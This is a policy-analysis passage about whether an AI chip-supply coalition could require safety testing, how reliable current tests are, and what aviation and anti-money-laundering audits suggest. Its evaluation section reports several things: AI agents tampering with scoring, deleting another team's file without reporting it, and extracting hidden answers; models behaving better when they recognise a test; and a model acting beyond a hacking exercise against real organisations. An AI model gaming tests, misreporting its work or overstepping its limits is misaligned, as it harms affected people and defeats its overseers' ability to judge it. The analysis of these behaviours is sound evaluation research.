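Helberg's case for leaving safety duties out rests partly on his view, stated at the June summit, that governments should approach AI mainly through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. It also rests on his complaint, quoted in Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026), that no existing grouping is "purpose-built to manage the AI economy". A group with a narrow economic purpose can start projects while a larger forum is still arguing over definitions.

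Helberg does not deny that models can be dangerous. He says the US government sees the danger "in a practical way", as threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity, and has been careful about releasing its most advanced models to protect its partners from attack. On this view, the host state deals with the risk at the source, so its partners do not need testing laws. The argument has some merit for most members, because they have no frontier developer for such a law to regulate.

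But the partners then have to accept the host state's judgement about which risks count and when to act on them. Amodei and the signatories of the Paris Call would test for biological weapons and loss of control as well as risks to infrastructure and cybersecurity. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, other countries had no say. The Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that European users had abruptly lost access because of a domestic American decision, without any European right of appeal.

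### The American position at the G20

Before a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, a White House official also said the United States would urge members not to create new international bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that the United States wanted to prevent the creation of any institution that could write rules, and was not offering rules of its own. Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

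The argument resembles Vice-President Vance's warning at the Paris summit of February 2025 that regulation could paralyse the technology. Even those who only partly share his worry can see the risk that a permanent body would fix a rule too early. Proposed compute thresholds have differed by a factor of ten thousand, and an institution that had chosen the wrong one might have struggled to get every government to agree to a correction.

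Still, this is an argument for rules that are easy to revise, and refusing to have a body also makes revision harder, because nobody has the job of doing it. The US position does not extend to existing organisations. In the week of the North Carolina meeting, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. If governments can use an existing body to monitor AI risks, they could perhaps use one for testing standards too.

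The G20 cannot compel any government, but Stan notes that national governments cite its language when they act at home. An agreed sentence against international oversight would therefore make Britain's task harder in 2027. The task would still be possible, because none of the four guardrails requires a new international body. The United States could accept independent checks by national institutes and still keep to its September position.

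### Adding safety terms later

A patient supporter of testing might let the supply-chain group grow first and ask for testing laws once its members have come to rely on it. Members would have less to lose at that point than they had as applicants, but perhaps not much less. Suppose that Tarvia, the invented host state, joined without a testing law and filled its data centres, and that a fifth of its chips need replacing at the start of each year. The group now demands the law, Tarvia refuses, and deliveries stop. Tarvia keeps 80 per cent of its computing power in the first year, 60 per cent in the second and none in the fifth. Over the five years it loses

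(20 + 40 + 60 + 80 + 100) / 500 = 60 per cent

of what it would have lost if the group had refused to supply it from the beginning. The loss would be larger if old chips quickly became useless for frontier work. A threat to cut off access to models would work faster still, as the Dutch discovered.

So members will probably depend on the group enough for the threat to matter. But the United States holds most of this power, so it would have to want testing duties for its partners, and in June it told them that it wanted lighter regulation. Pax Silica's declaration is also non-binding, so there is no procedure for imposing a new term on a member that objects.

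Using the threat would also weaken it. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models after the June withdrawal, and that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, defends the group as flexible because the United States can make a separate bargain with each partner based on what that partner does best. But Bean also warns that the group will falter unless partners see clear benefits. Bean finds few tangible results in its first months, so the group is in a poor position to ask more of its partners.

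More gently, the members that already say they want compulsory testing could draft a testing agreement among themselves, open it to other members, and ask for some practical advantage in return. The San Francisco Declaration shows that some members can sign an additional text without the rest. Of the 20 countries behind the September call at its launch, eight were also in Pax Silica: Australia, Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The European Union had also joined both. These members evidently saw no conflict between the two, and the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) attributes Dutch membership to economic security and the country's role in the chip industry.

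The State Department plans to try out a system in Panama that might provide that advantage. It would verify cargoes of chips and other AI goods and speed approved shipments through customs. Faster customs would be a modest reward for passing a testing law. The system might be more useful for enforcement. Bean expects its tracking data to help governments apply export controls to AI chips, and a coalition would need much the same data to withhold chips from states without testing laws. The department offered up to $50 million for the work in August, but by mid-November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that the department had chosen anyone to build the system.

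## Whether current tests are reliable enough to decide membership

Current safety tests are good enough for a coalition to require states to run them, but too unreliable for it to admit or refuse a state based on the scores. It would be hard to justify cutting a country off from chips because of an unreliable test.

### What a coalition needs from a test

Competent testers should get about the same result when they test the same model. The result should also predict how the model will behave after release, when millions of people use it in ways the testers didn't anticipate. Neither a developer nor its government should be able to rig the result, for example by training the model on the questions or reporting only the best of ten runs.

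A test can give consistent results and predict real-world performance but still be easy to cheat. An eye chart gives much the same result at every optician's and predicts fairly well whether a driver can read a road sign, but anyone who has memorised the letters will pass. AI testers must keep their questions secret to stop developers training on them, but other testers need to see the questions to repeat the work.

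### What the Network's members agree on

After their San Diego meeting in December 2025, the Network's members set out eight areas of consensus, which UK AISI published. In plain words, evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before designing it;
- report their methods and choices fully enough for others to repeat the work;
- match the set-up to the purpose, which may be to find the best a model can do or to see how it performs in ordinary use;
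- check the quality of their results even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are, and design tests that carry over to real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The members left five questions open. One, how flexible a report template should be, is unlikely to decide anyone's membership. The other four could come up in an admission dispute.

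Suppose a coalition refuses Tarvia, the invented host state, because its developer's model did badly on a test about biological weapons. Tarvia asks for the questions and transcripts so that its own institute can repeat the test. The coalition hesitates because the material might help someone make a weapon. The Network has not settled what evaluators should share, and until it does, Tarvia has to accept a refusal it cannot check. If both sides could agree on an institute they trusted, it could repeat the test in confidence.

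Tarvia might also object that the coalition tested the wrong thing. Its developer sells the model inside a product with filters that block dangerous requests, and the members have not agreed on how to test the whole product. Results with and without such safeguards can differ greatly. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a realistic company network with no deliberately planted weakness, but the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards and warned that the results did not reflect public use. A coalition would want the results without safeguards if it were worried about theft of the weights, and the results with them if it were worried about what ordinary customers could do.

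Money is another source of disagreement, because the members did not decide what evaluators should prioritize when they cannot afford everything. The British institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate a model's capabilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The same model could therefore pass at a poorly funded institute and fail at a well-funded one. The effect probably varies by model and task, since doubling the text budget made almost no difference in the Network's joint test of hacking agents.

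The members also disagreed about whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how what it measures could lead to harm. Without one, a coalition has no good reason to set the pass mark at 60 instead of 70. Even with one, experts can differ about whether an AI model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a good deal of other unpublished data, which is more than Tarvia's assessors would usually have.

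### Twenty models and their cheating rates

The AI security company Gray Swan published a large comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

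InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Ordinary measurement error can't explain such a wide gap between the best and worst models. The gap matters to a government deciding which model to use in its tax office.

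Smaller gaps are much less dependable. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that another group's unfinished benchmark put Fable 5.2 at about 10 per cent and Opus 5.5 at about 30. With a limit of 15 per cent, both models would pass Gray Swan's test, but only Fable 5.2 would pass the other. The groups used different tasks, so their results could differ without either having made a mistake. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that developers can't train on them, which is sensible but makes it harder for outsiders to find out why the results differ.

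Small changes in a test's wording can also affect its result. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that it was taking a test of "your ability" to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never mentioned it. When Hoang added that the model's own ability meant what it could work out by itself, it used the program in none of five games. Whether the first 20 games were cheating depends on how one interprets the instructions, so an applicant refused membership over such a result could dispute it.

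Somebody also has to decide which runs count as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that testers usually rely on people or AI judges, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one. This works for the planted shortcuts, though a model may find others.

Cheating also distorts measurements of ability. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task the model could complete, measured by the time the task would take a person. The estimate depended heavily on how METR identified and counted attempts to cheat. The model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success may overstate the model's ability,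 but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have been able to complete the task without cheating.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in earlier models. Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) reports that the model suspected a test in 85 per cent of runs in the British institute's evaluation. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that a model that notices a test may give the answers evaluators expect. If it does, the result predicts little about its behaviour in daily use.

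Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. A coalition would need to know how much behaviour changes, and there is little evidence on this. peralice added one line to the instructions of a task on which Anthropic's models often cheated, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice called it very tentative. But it suggests that some models now behave better when told they are being tested, and that a good score may partly reflect how obvious the test was.

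Developers have published less than one would like about how reliable these tests are. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its audits and found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43 per cent figure could come from a model that becomes more careful when tested or from one that plays along because it thinks the test is a game.

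In 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise at the UK AISI, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested. A coalition's assessors would face the same uncertainty about any model whose scores had improved.

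### METR's review and the institute's letter

If tests of behaviour are doubtful, a developer can still argue that its model is not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions. Their main reason was the models' limited capability, and they gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, although it removed nothing.

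The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker with each new model, and testers may struggle to tell when it no longer holds. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. If a coalition had required proof that the model lacked some ability, assessors would have had to either refuse to admit the state or rely on past trends.

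The people who run Britain's tests are equally cautious. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the AI Security Institute's director and research director, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026. Faisal quotes them as saying there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe, and warned that AI development could speed up while the ability to monitor AI systems weakens. They believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were highly uncertain about this.

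Testing is still useful despite these limits. If testers find that a model helps a novice make a virus, that danger is real whatever else they missed. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the danger may lie in something they did not try or in behaviour that did not appear during testing. A coalition that treated every clean result as proof of safety would therefore be relying on the less reliable kind of result.

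### A duty to test and a duty to pass

A coalition could require a state to make sure that tests take place and the results are published, or it could require the state's models to pass. People who favour "testing conditions" do not always say which they mean, and measurement error matters much more if models must pass.

Suppose the coalition admits a state only if its model cheats in no more than 5 per cent of test runs. Tarvia's model would cheat 4 per cent of the time over a very long series of tests, so Tarvia ought to get in. Norland, another invented applicant, has a model with a long-run rate of 7 per cent and ought to be refused. The examiners run each model 100 times and pass it if it cheats five times or fewer. If *p* is the long-run rate and the runs are independent, the chance of a pass is

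Σ C(100, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to 5,

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 100 runs involve cheating. The last column gives the same calculation for 1,000 runs and a limit of 50.

| Applicant | Long-run rate | Mistake | Chance with 100 runs | Chance with 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarvia | 4% | Wrong refusal | 21% | 5% |
| Norland | 7% | Wrong admission | 29% | Under 1% |

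With 100 runs, the coalition would wrongly refuse Tarvia about one time in five and wrongly admit Norland more than one time in four. Real tests would probably be somewhat less accurate, because repeated runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other and so add less information than independent runs.

Running more tests reduces these mistakes but does not correct for evaluation awareness. If Norland's model cheats 12 per cent of the time in ordinary use but only 4 per cent when it recognises a test, increasing the number of runs from 100 to 1,000 raises its chance of wrongly passing from 79 to 95 per cent.

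Retakes help the worse applicant. With the original 7 per cent rate and 100 runs, Norland has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts, so a coalition would have to limit attempts or count them all. States with many models, on the other hand, are more likely to have one fail. If Tarvia had four models, each with a rate of 4 per cent, the chance of at least one failing would be 61 per cent. The United States already faces this difficulty. On Gray Swan's figures, a 5 per cent limit would pass GPT-6.2 Astra and fail Grok 4.7, both made by American companies. The United States would therefore be excluded if every model had to pass, but admitted with Grok still on sale if one pass were enough.

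Under a duty to test, Tarvia's membership depends on whether the tests took place before release, whether the testers had proper access, and whether the published report is complete, not on whether its model cheated five times or six. Assessors can still misjudge these criteria, and a government could satisfy a careless assessor by commissioning an easy test. The Network's eight principles help because an assessor can check whether a report explains its purpose, describes its methods and states its uncertainty. A state also has less reason to hide a bad result if it can publish it without losing its chips.

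If membership doesn't depend on test results, a state could publish an alarming result, let the company release the model anyway, and remain a member in good standing. A coalition can address much of this problem by requiring each member to have a national authority that can stop a release, and by asking that authority to explain its decisions. The authority would still have to interpret uncertain results, and it would sometimes be wrong. But if it wrongly holds back a safe model, the company can gather more evidence and try again in a few weeks, whereas a state wrongly refused membership could lose a year's supply of chips, and its government might well lose interest in the coalition. Releasing a dangerous model may be impossible to undo, so the authority should ask for more tests when a result is close to the threshold.

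### How other industries used imperfect tests

Supporters of testing can point out that aviation and medicine also relied on imperfect tests. The British manufacturer de Havilland tested the fuselage of its Comet airliner for metal fatigue, yet two Comets broke up in the air from fatigue in 1954. Investigators found that the company had put its test section under extra pressure before the fatigue test, which strengthened the metal and made it last longer than the aircraft in service. Engineers and regulators then improved fatigue testing. Drug trials miss side effects too rare to appear among a few thousand patients, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a medicine and sometimes withdraw it.

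The comparison holds best for how tests improve. Testers have to run them, compare the results with what happens in use, and change the tests when the two disagree. AI testers will be able to do this much better if states publish results and report incidents. Even evaluation awareness has a rough precedent. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions while it ran, and the European Union later added tests on the road. AI testers could similarly compare a model's scores with records of its behaviour in ordinary use. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote deliberately, a model's ability to recognise tests may develop without anyone intending it.

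The comparison is weaker on how long designs last and whether products can be recalled. An airliner's design may stay in service for decades, but a new frontier model can make a set of tests outdated within months. Regulators can ground an aircraft or recall a drug, but they can't retrieve model weights once people have downloaded them. AI authorities will therefore have fewer chances to learn from a mistake before it does serious harm. This is a reason to start testing early and be cautious about releases, but it does little to justify making a state's membership depend on a test score. Britain, for example, kept its place in international aviation after the Comet failed and lost its certificate.

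## Aviation safety audits as a model for auditing a state's testing capacity

A coalition that asks states to test their AI models, regardless of how the models score, still has to check that the states test properly. It would have to assess each state's testing capacity, meaning the law, staff, computing power, model access and money it needs to test models or supervise those who do. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, has run similar audits since 1999 to assess how well governments oversee aviation safety.

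### How ICAO audits a government

According to ICAO, its auditors examine the government authority responsible for civil aviation, not the airlines, which that authority supervises. Trager and colleagues proposed a scheme for certifying states that divides the work in the same way.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* lists eight "critical elements" auditors look for. A state must establish the first five: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with enough money and people, qualified technical staff, and guidance and tools for those staff. It must then use them to license companies and individuals, keep them under surveillance, and make sure problems get fixed.

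The auditors work through a list of protocol questions. The edition they used from 2022 to 2024 had 790, each belonging to one critical element and one technical area, such as aircraft operations or accident investigation. They mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory, and leave out questions that do not apply, for instance about aircraft design in a country that builds no aircraft. The result is the effective implementation score:

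score = (satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions) × 100.

Every unsatisfactory answer becomes a finding. The state draws up a corrective action plan, and ICAO changes the answer only after checking the evidence. It can check a new regulation from its headquarters in Montreal, but it usually has to send a team to see whether inspectors are carrying out inspections. Nigeria scored 70.12 per cent in 2023, and a team returned in April 2026 to collect evidence of what it had done since (allAfrica's *Nigeria*, 2026). The score rose to 91.45 per cent, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. Corrections elsewhere are not keeping up with new findings; ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 2,862 findings identified in 2025 and only 985 closed.

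If all 790 questions apply, one unsatisfactory answer lowers the score by only 0.13 points, however dangerous the failing, so ICAO reports the worst problems separately as "significant safety concerns". It declares one when a state creates an immediate risk to international aviation by letting a licence holder, such as an airline, keep using its licence without meeting the minimum requirements. All member states receive the technical details and can decide for themselves how to respond. ICAO (2025) reported eleven new concerns between 2022 and 2024. At the end of that period, nine concerns, including one from 2018, were open in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

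States sometimes postpone their audits, as they did with ten planned activities in those three years. ICAO's manual now lets it respond in steps, from formally demanding information to raising a significant safety concern if appropriate. An AI coalition would need a similar rule, because otherwise a government with something to hide could postpone its audit indefinitely and remain a member.

### Better laws than inspections

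ICAO's *MIDANPIRG/23 & RASG-MID/13 Report* gives a world average of 70.41 per cent on 8 June 2026 and a Middle East average of 77.36 per cent. ICAO (2026) told aviation authorities in Europe and the North Atlantic that their region averaged 77.97 per cent in 2025, almost unchanged since 2023. The Asia-Pacific average was 66.6 per cent in January, according to FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026). BusinessDay, citing the airlines' trade association, IATA, put Sub-Saharan Africa at 60.34 per cent, against a global target of 75. Changes of a point or so may mean little, since ICAO has published two different world averages for the end of 2024, 68.67 and 67.71 per cent.

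Between 2014 and 2024, average scores rose by 9.6 points for the five elements that a state establishes, but by only 3.7 for the three that it has to carry out. The resolution of safety issues has the lowest average of any element, at 57.1 per cent. States in western and central Africa averaged 82.6 per cent for their aviation laws and 35.7 per cent for resolving safety issues.

A government can improve its laws more easily than it can find inspectors, because it can adapt another country's laws. ICAO found better legal scores in states that had done this, although 35 per cent of them had no full process for keeping the rules up to date. About 45 per cent of states do not ensure that their authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified people, partly because the industry pays more. AI regulators would probably have even more trouble, given what frontier developers pay.

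### Category 1 and Category 2

The United States runs its own programme, which carries a direct commercial penalty. Since 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated other governments' oversight, using ICAO's standards and the same eight elements. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* stresses that the FAA rates the country's ability to meet them, not an individual airline's. FAA staff normally visit the country and work through a standard checklist, but FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) explains that they may use other reliable information instead.

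The FAA places a country in Category 1 if it meets the standards and in Category 2 if it does not. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lists five deficiencies, including missing laws, untrained staff and poor surveillance, any one of which is enough for Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States under closer FAA surveillance, but may not add any with their own aircraft. Airlines that do not yet fly there may not start. Airlines in either group can avoid these limits by hiring aircraft and crew from an airline under a Category 1 regulator.

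The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021, as Snoopeasy's *What Is An FAA Category One Safety Rating?* (2021) mentions. Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States, while American airlines could keep expanding on the same routes. Mexico amended its aviation law in May 2023, and the FAA restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023, nearly 28 months after the downgrade. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) still lists Mexico in Category 1 as of April 2025, and Bangladesh in Category 2. But Mexico had also spent four months in Category 2 in 2010, so the penalty can evidently get a country to fix its regulator without preventing later lapses.

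Mexico's regulator failed the assessment, and its airlines bore the consequences. This gives even a well-run airline a strong reason to lobby for a better regulator, though it seems unfair to that airline. An AI coalition could use the same mechanism. If a member's oversight deteriorated, the others could let its developers' existing models stay on sale but accept no new ones, or supply replacement chips but none for expansion. Governments would probably agree to that more readily than to expelling a member.

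### Do audits change anything?

ICAO's main evidence that its audits save lives is a comparison of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024 with a projection. Its analysts took the lowest accident rate from the years before the audit programme began and applied it to each year's traffic. The projected number of accidents rose with traffic, while the actual number fell. The audits may have contributed to the fall, but ICAO acknowledges that better aircraft and many other factors did too. The analysis cannot separate these causes because it has no comparison group of unaudited states.

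Regions with higher audit scores do not always have lower accident rates. Africa has low audit scores, and its accident rate in 2025 was 7.86 per million flights, against a world rate of 1.32 (IATA). Europe has high scores, but its rate was 2.70 per million departures, above the world's 2.2 (ICAO). The two organisations count accidents differently, so the IATA rates can't be safely compared with the ICAO rates. The African figures are consistent with the idea that good oversight prevents accidents, but poverty could also explain both the low scores and the high accident rate, since poorer countries may have weaker regulators, older aircraft and worse runways. Europe's rate is based on 25 accidents, only one of which was fatal.

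Accidents have become too rare to be much use for judging any one regulator. At a rate of 2.2 accidents per million departures, a country with 50,000 departures a year should expect one about every nine years. Death counts are even less informative. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people.

Repeat audits at least show whether regulators improve. From 2014 to 2024, 50 of them found a higher score than before, by 20.76 points on average, and 39 found a lower one, by 15.34. ICAO takes the overall gain of 4.94 points as a sign that its programme works. The more recent figures are less encouraging. Between 2022 and 2024, 25 scores rose by an average of 11.16 points and 17 fell by 16.98, which works out at a change of

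(25 × 11.16 − 17 × 16.98) / 42 = −0.2 points.

Some of the swings may come from changes in the questions or the auditors. Even so, a state that had good oversight at its last audit may well have lost it since, so a coalition should put an expiry date on any certificate it issues.

There is less evidence on whether publishing the results makes a difference. By mid-2008 every ICAO member had agreed to make some of its audit results public, either as a full report or as a one-page chart. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) thought it an open question whether this achieved accountability. Anyone can now look up a state's score in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, and Fiji's aviation authority has advertised its score of 76.25 per cent. But a government with a poor score has good reason to keep quiet about it, and few passengers would think to look it up.

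### Auditing Tarvia

All eight elements have a counterpart in AI. The table gives one for each, with the results of an imaginary audit of Tarvia, the invented host state. In this audit, 100 questions apply.

| Critical element | What the auditors would look for | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Primary law | A duty to test before release, a right to demand the model, and a power to stop the release | 9 of 10 |
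| Detailed regulations | Which models and dangers the duty covers, and by when | 11 of 12 |
| Regulator | A secure budget, clear functions, and rules against conflicts of interest | 11 of 12 |
| Qualified staff | People who can design a test and recognise a bad result, and salaries that keep them | 11 of 14 |
| Guidance and tools | Computing power, secure premises, and access to models with and without their filters | 10 of 12 |
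| Approval | A documented decision on each model before release | 13 of 14 |
| Surveillance | Checks on updates, incidents and the company's own testing after release | 11 of 14 |
| Correction of problems | Deadlines, penalties, and records showing that the company fixed the fault | 10 of 12 |

Tarvia scores 86 per cent, far above the average for aviation, and no element is below 78. Its one failing on the law is that the regulator can ask for an unreleased model but cannot demand it. The developer has always agreed, so the approval records look excellent. However, the regulator may stop a release only if a test has revealed a danger. If the developer suspects that its next model would fail and declines to hand it over, the regulator will have no test evidence and will have to let the release go ahead, despite Tarvia's 86 satisfactory answers.

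An average is misleading here because a strong element cannot make up for a missing one. Four things must go right for a test to stop a dangerous release: the regulator gets the model, the testers find the danger, the regulator refuses permission, and the company obeys. If each happens 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the system stops 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, of dangerous releases. If the regulator gets the model only 10 per cent of the time, the system stops just 0.1 × 0.9³, or 7 per cent, of them, while the average of the four figures falls only from 90 to 70 per cent, about the world average in aviation.

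ICAO partly deals with this by calculating a second score from its priority questions, those with a significant effect on operational safety. That would help only a little in Tarvia's case, since one failure among 20 priority questions would still give it 95 per cent. The FAA's rule that one serious deficiency is enough to fail a state works better. A coalition could name a few requirements that a state must meet whatever its overall score, such as a right to obtain the model, staff who can test it, a decision before release and a power to stop it. The overall score would still be useful for deciding which states needed help and how soon to revisit them.

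A rule like this makes every judgement about those requirements more consequential, so the auditors would have to publish the evidence they expect and let the state reply before they decide. The coalition would also need its own version of a significant safety concern. If a member let a developer release a model without the tests the member's law required, the other members should hear about it at once, not at the next audit.

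### Grading laws and results separately

ICAO combines its answers about laws and practice into one score, while the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grades the two separately. Assessors from other countries grade a state's laws from compliant to non-compliant against 40 recommendations on money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons. They also visit the country and grade its effectiveness from high to low on 11 outcomes, such as whether it convicts money launderers and confiscates their profits.

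The two grades can differ widely. The FATF's 2022 review found that, of the 120 countries it had assessed, 52 per cent had the laws needed to establish who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent were effective at doing so. Under the rules of its last full round of evaluations, low effectiveness on six of the 11 outcomes was enough to bring a country under review for the FATF's public "grey list", even if its laws were in order.

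ICAO's three practical elements come close to grading effectiveness, and ICAO trains its auditors to distinguish processes that people use from those that exist only on paper. But these elements mostly concern whether the regulator did its work, such as inspecting an airline on schedule. The FATF also assesses the results of that work. In Tarvia, its assessors might ask whether the regulator had examined the last three frontier models in time, what it found, and what the developer changed in response.

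If the regulator examined all three models and found nothing wrong, auditors could not tell from the records alone whether the models were safe or the testers had missed something. The coalition could give the regulator's staff a model with a planted dangerous capability and see whether they found it. This would be a harder test than repeating a known benchmark, because the staff would have to decide what to look for. Auditors would still need a real case to judge whether the regulator would stand up to the country's most valuable company.

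The FATF also provides better evidence than aviation of the effects of publication. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries were quicker to pass laws against terrorist financing that met the FATF's standard, and attributed much of this to pressure from banks and investors. A list can therefore hurt a country even when no government imposes a penalty, but this depends on banks that already check the risk of every country they deal with. A company choosing a chatbot may not care how good the developer's regulator is unless the company's insurer cares.

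### Where AI differs from aviation

ICAO's audit questions are based on a 1944 treaty and on detailed technical standards that its members have revised ever since. AI has no comparable treaty or standards. The Network's members have agreed on how to run and report some kinds of test, but not on which results are too dangerous or how strong a safeguard must be. For now, auditors could answer many questions only by checking whether a state had a rule, not whether the rule was any good. States that had written the most rules would therefore tend to score higher than they should in the first audits.

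Aviation regulators also get far more practice. Airlines made 38 million flights in 2025, many of them on the same few types of aircraft, and inspectors see the same faults again and again. Tarvia's regulator oversees one developer, which might release two or three important models a year. An auditor would have very few of the regulator's decisions to judge, and the models would differ so much that a good decision on one might be little evidence of how well the regulator would handle the next. There is also no long record of AI accidents from which to learn which questions matter most, so a coalition would have to choose its essential requirements by argument and change them when an incident proved it wrong.

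ICAO's pace would be far too slow for AI. It completed 36 full audits from 2022 to 2024, and at that rate would need 16 years to audit all its members. It was slightly faster in 2025, with 15 audits and six follow-up missions, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over ICAO's monitoring work in 2026, sees a clear need to explore time limits for old results. An AI audit would be out of date within a year or so, because a regulator that could competently test the chatbots of 2024 may not know how to test the agents of 2026.

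The small number of frontier developers would make audits easier for an AI coalition. ICAO has 114 qualified auditors and specialists on its roster for 187 audited states, whereas a coalition with three or four host states could visit each of them every year with a much smaller team. Recruiting that team would be harder than funding it, because most people who could judge a frontier test work for a developer or for one of the institutes under audit. The coalition would have to keep them away from their own employers' files.

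China and the United States, the countries that matter most, have accepted this kind of audit in aviation. ICAO audited both in 2024. It probably helps that the auditors ask for training records and inspection reports and don't need to see engine designs. AI auditors would likewise have to avoid asking for model weights and training methods. They could ask the regulator for the date it received each model, the tests it ran, its decision and the company's response, minus any details that might help someone build a weapon.

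## Different duties for states with and without frontier developers

Most members of a large AI coalition would have no frontier model to test. The coalition could still ask every member to adopt the same testing law, or it could match each member's duties to what its companies and data centres do.

### Where the developers and data centres are

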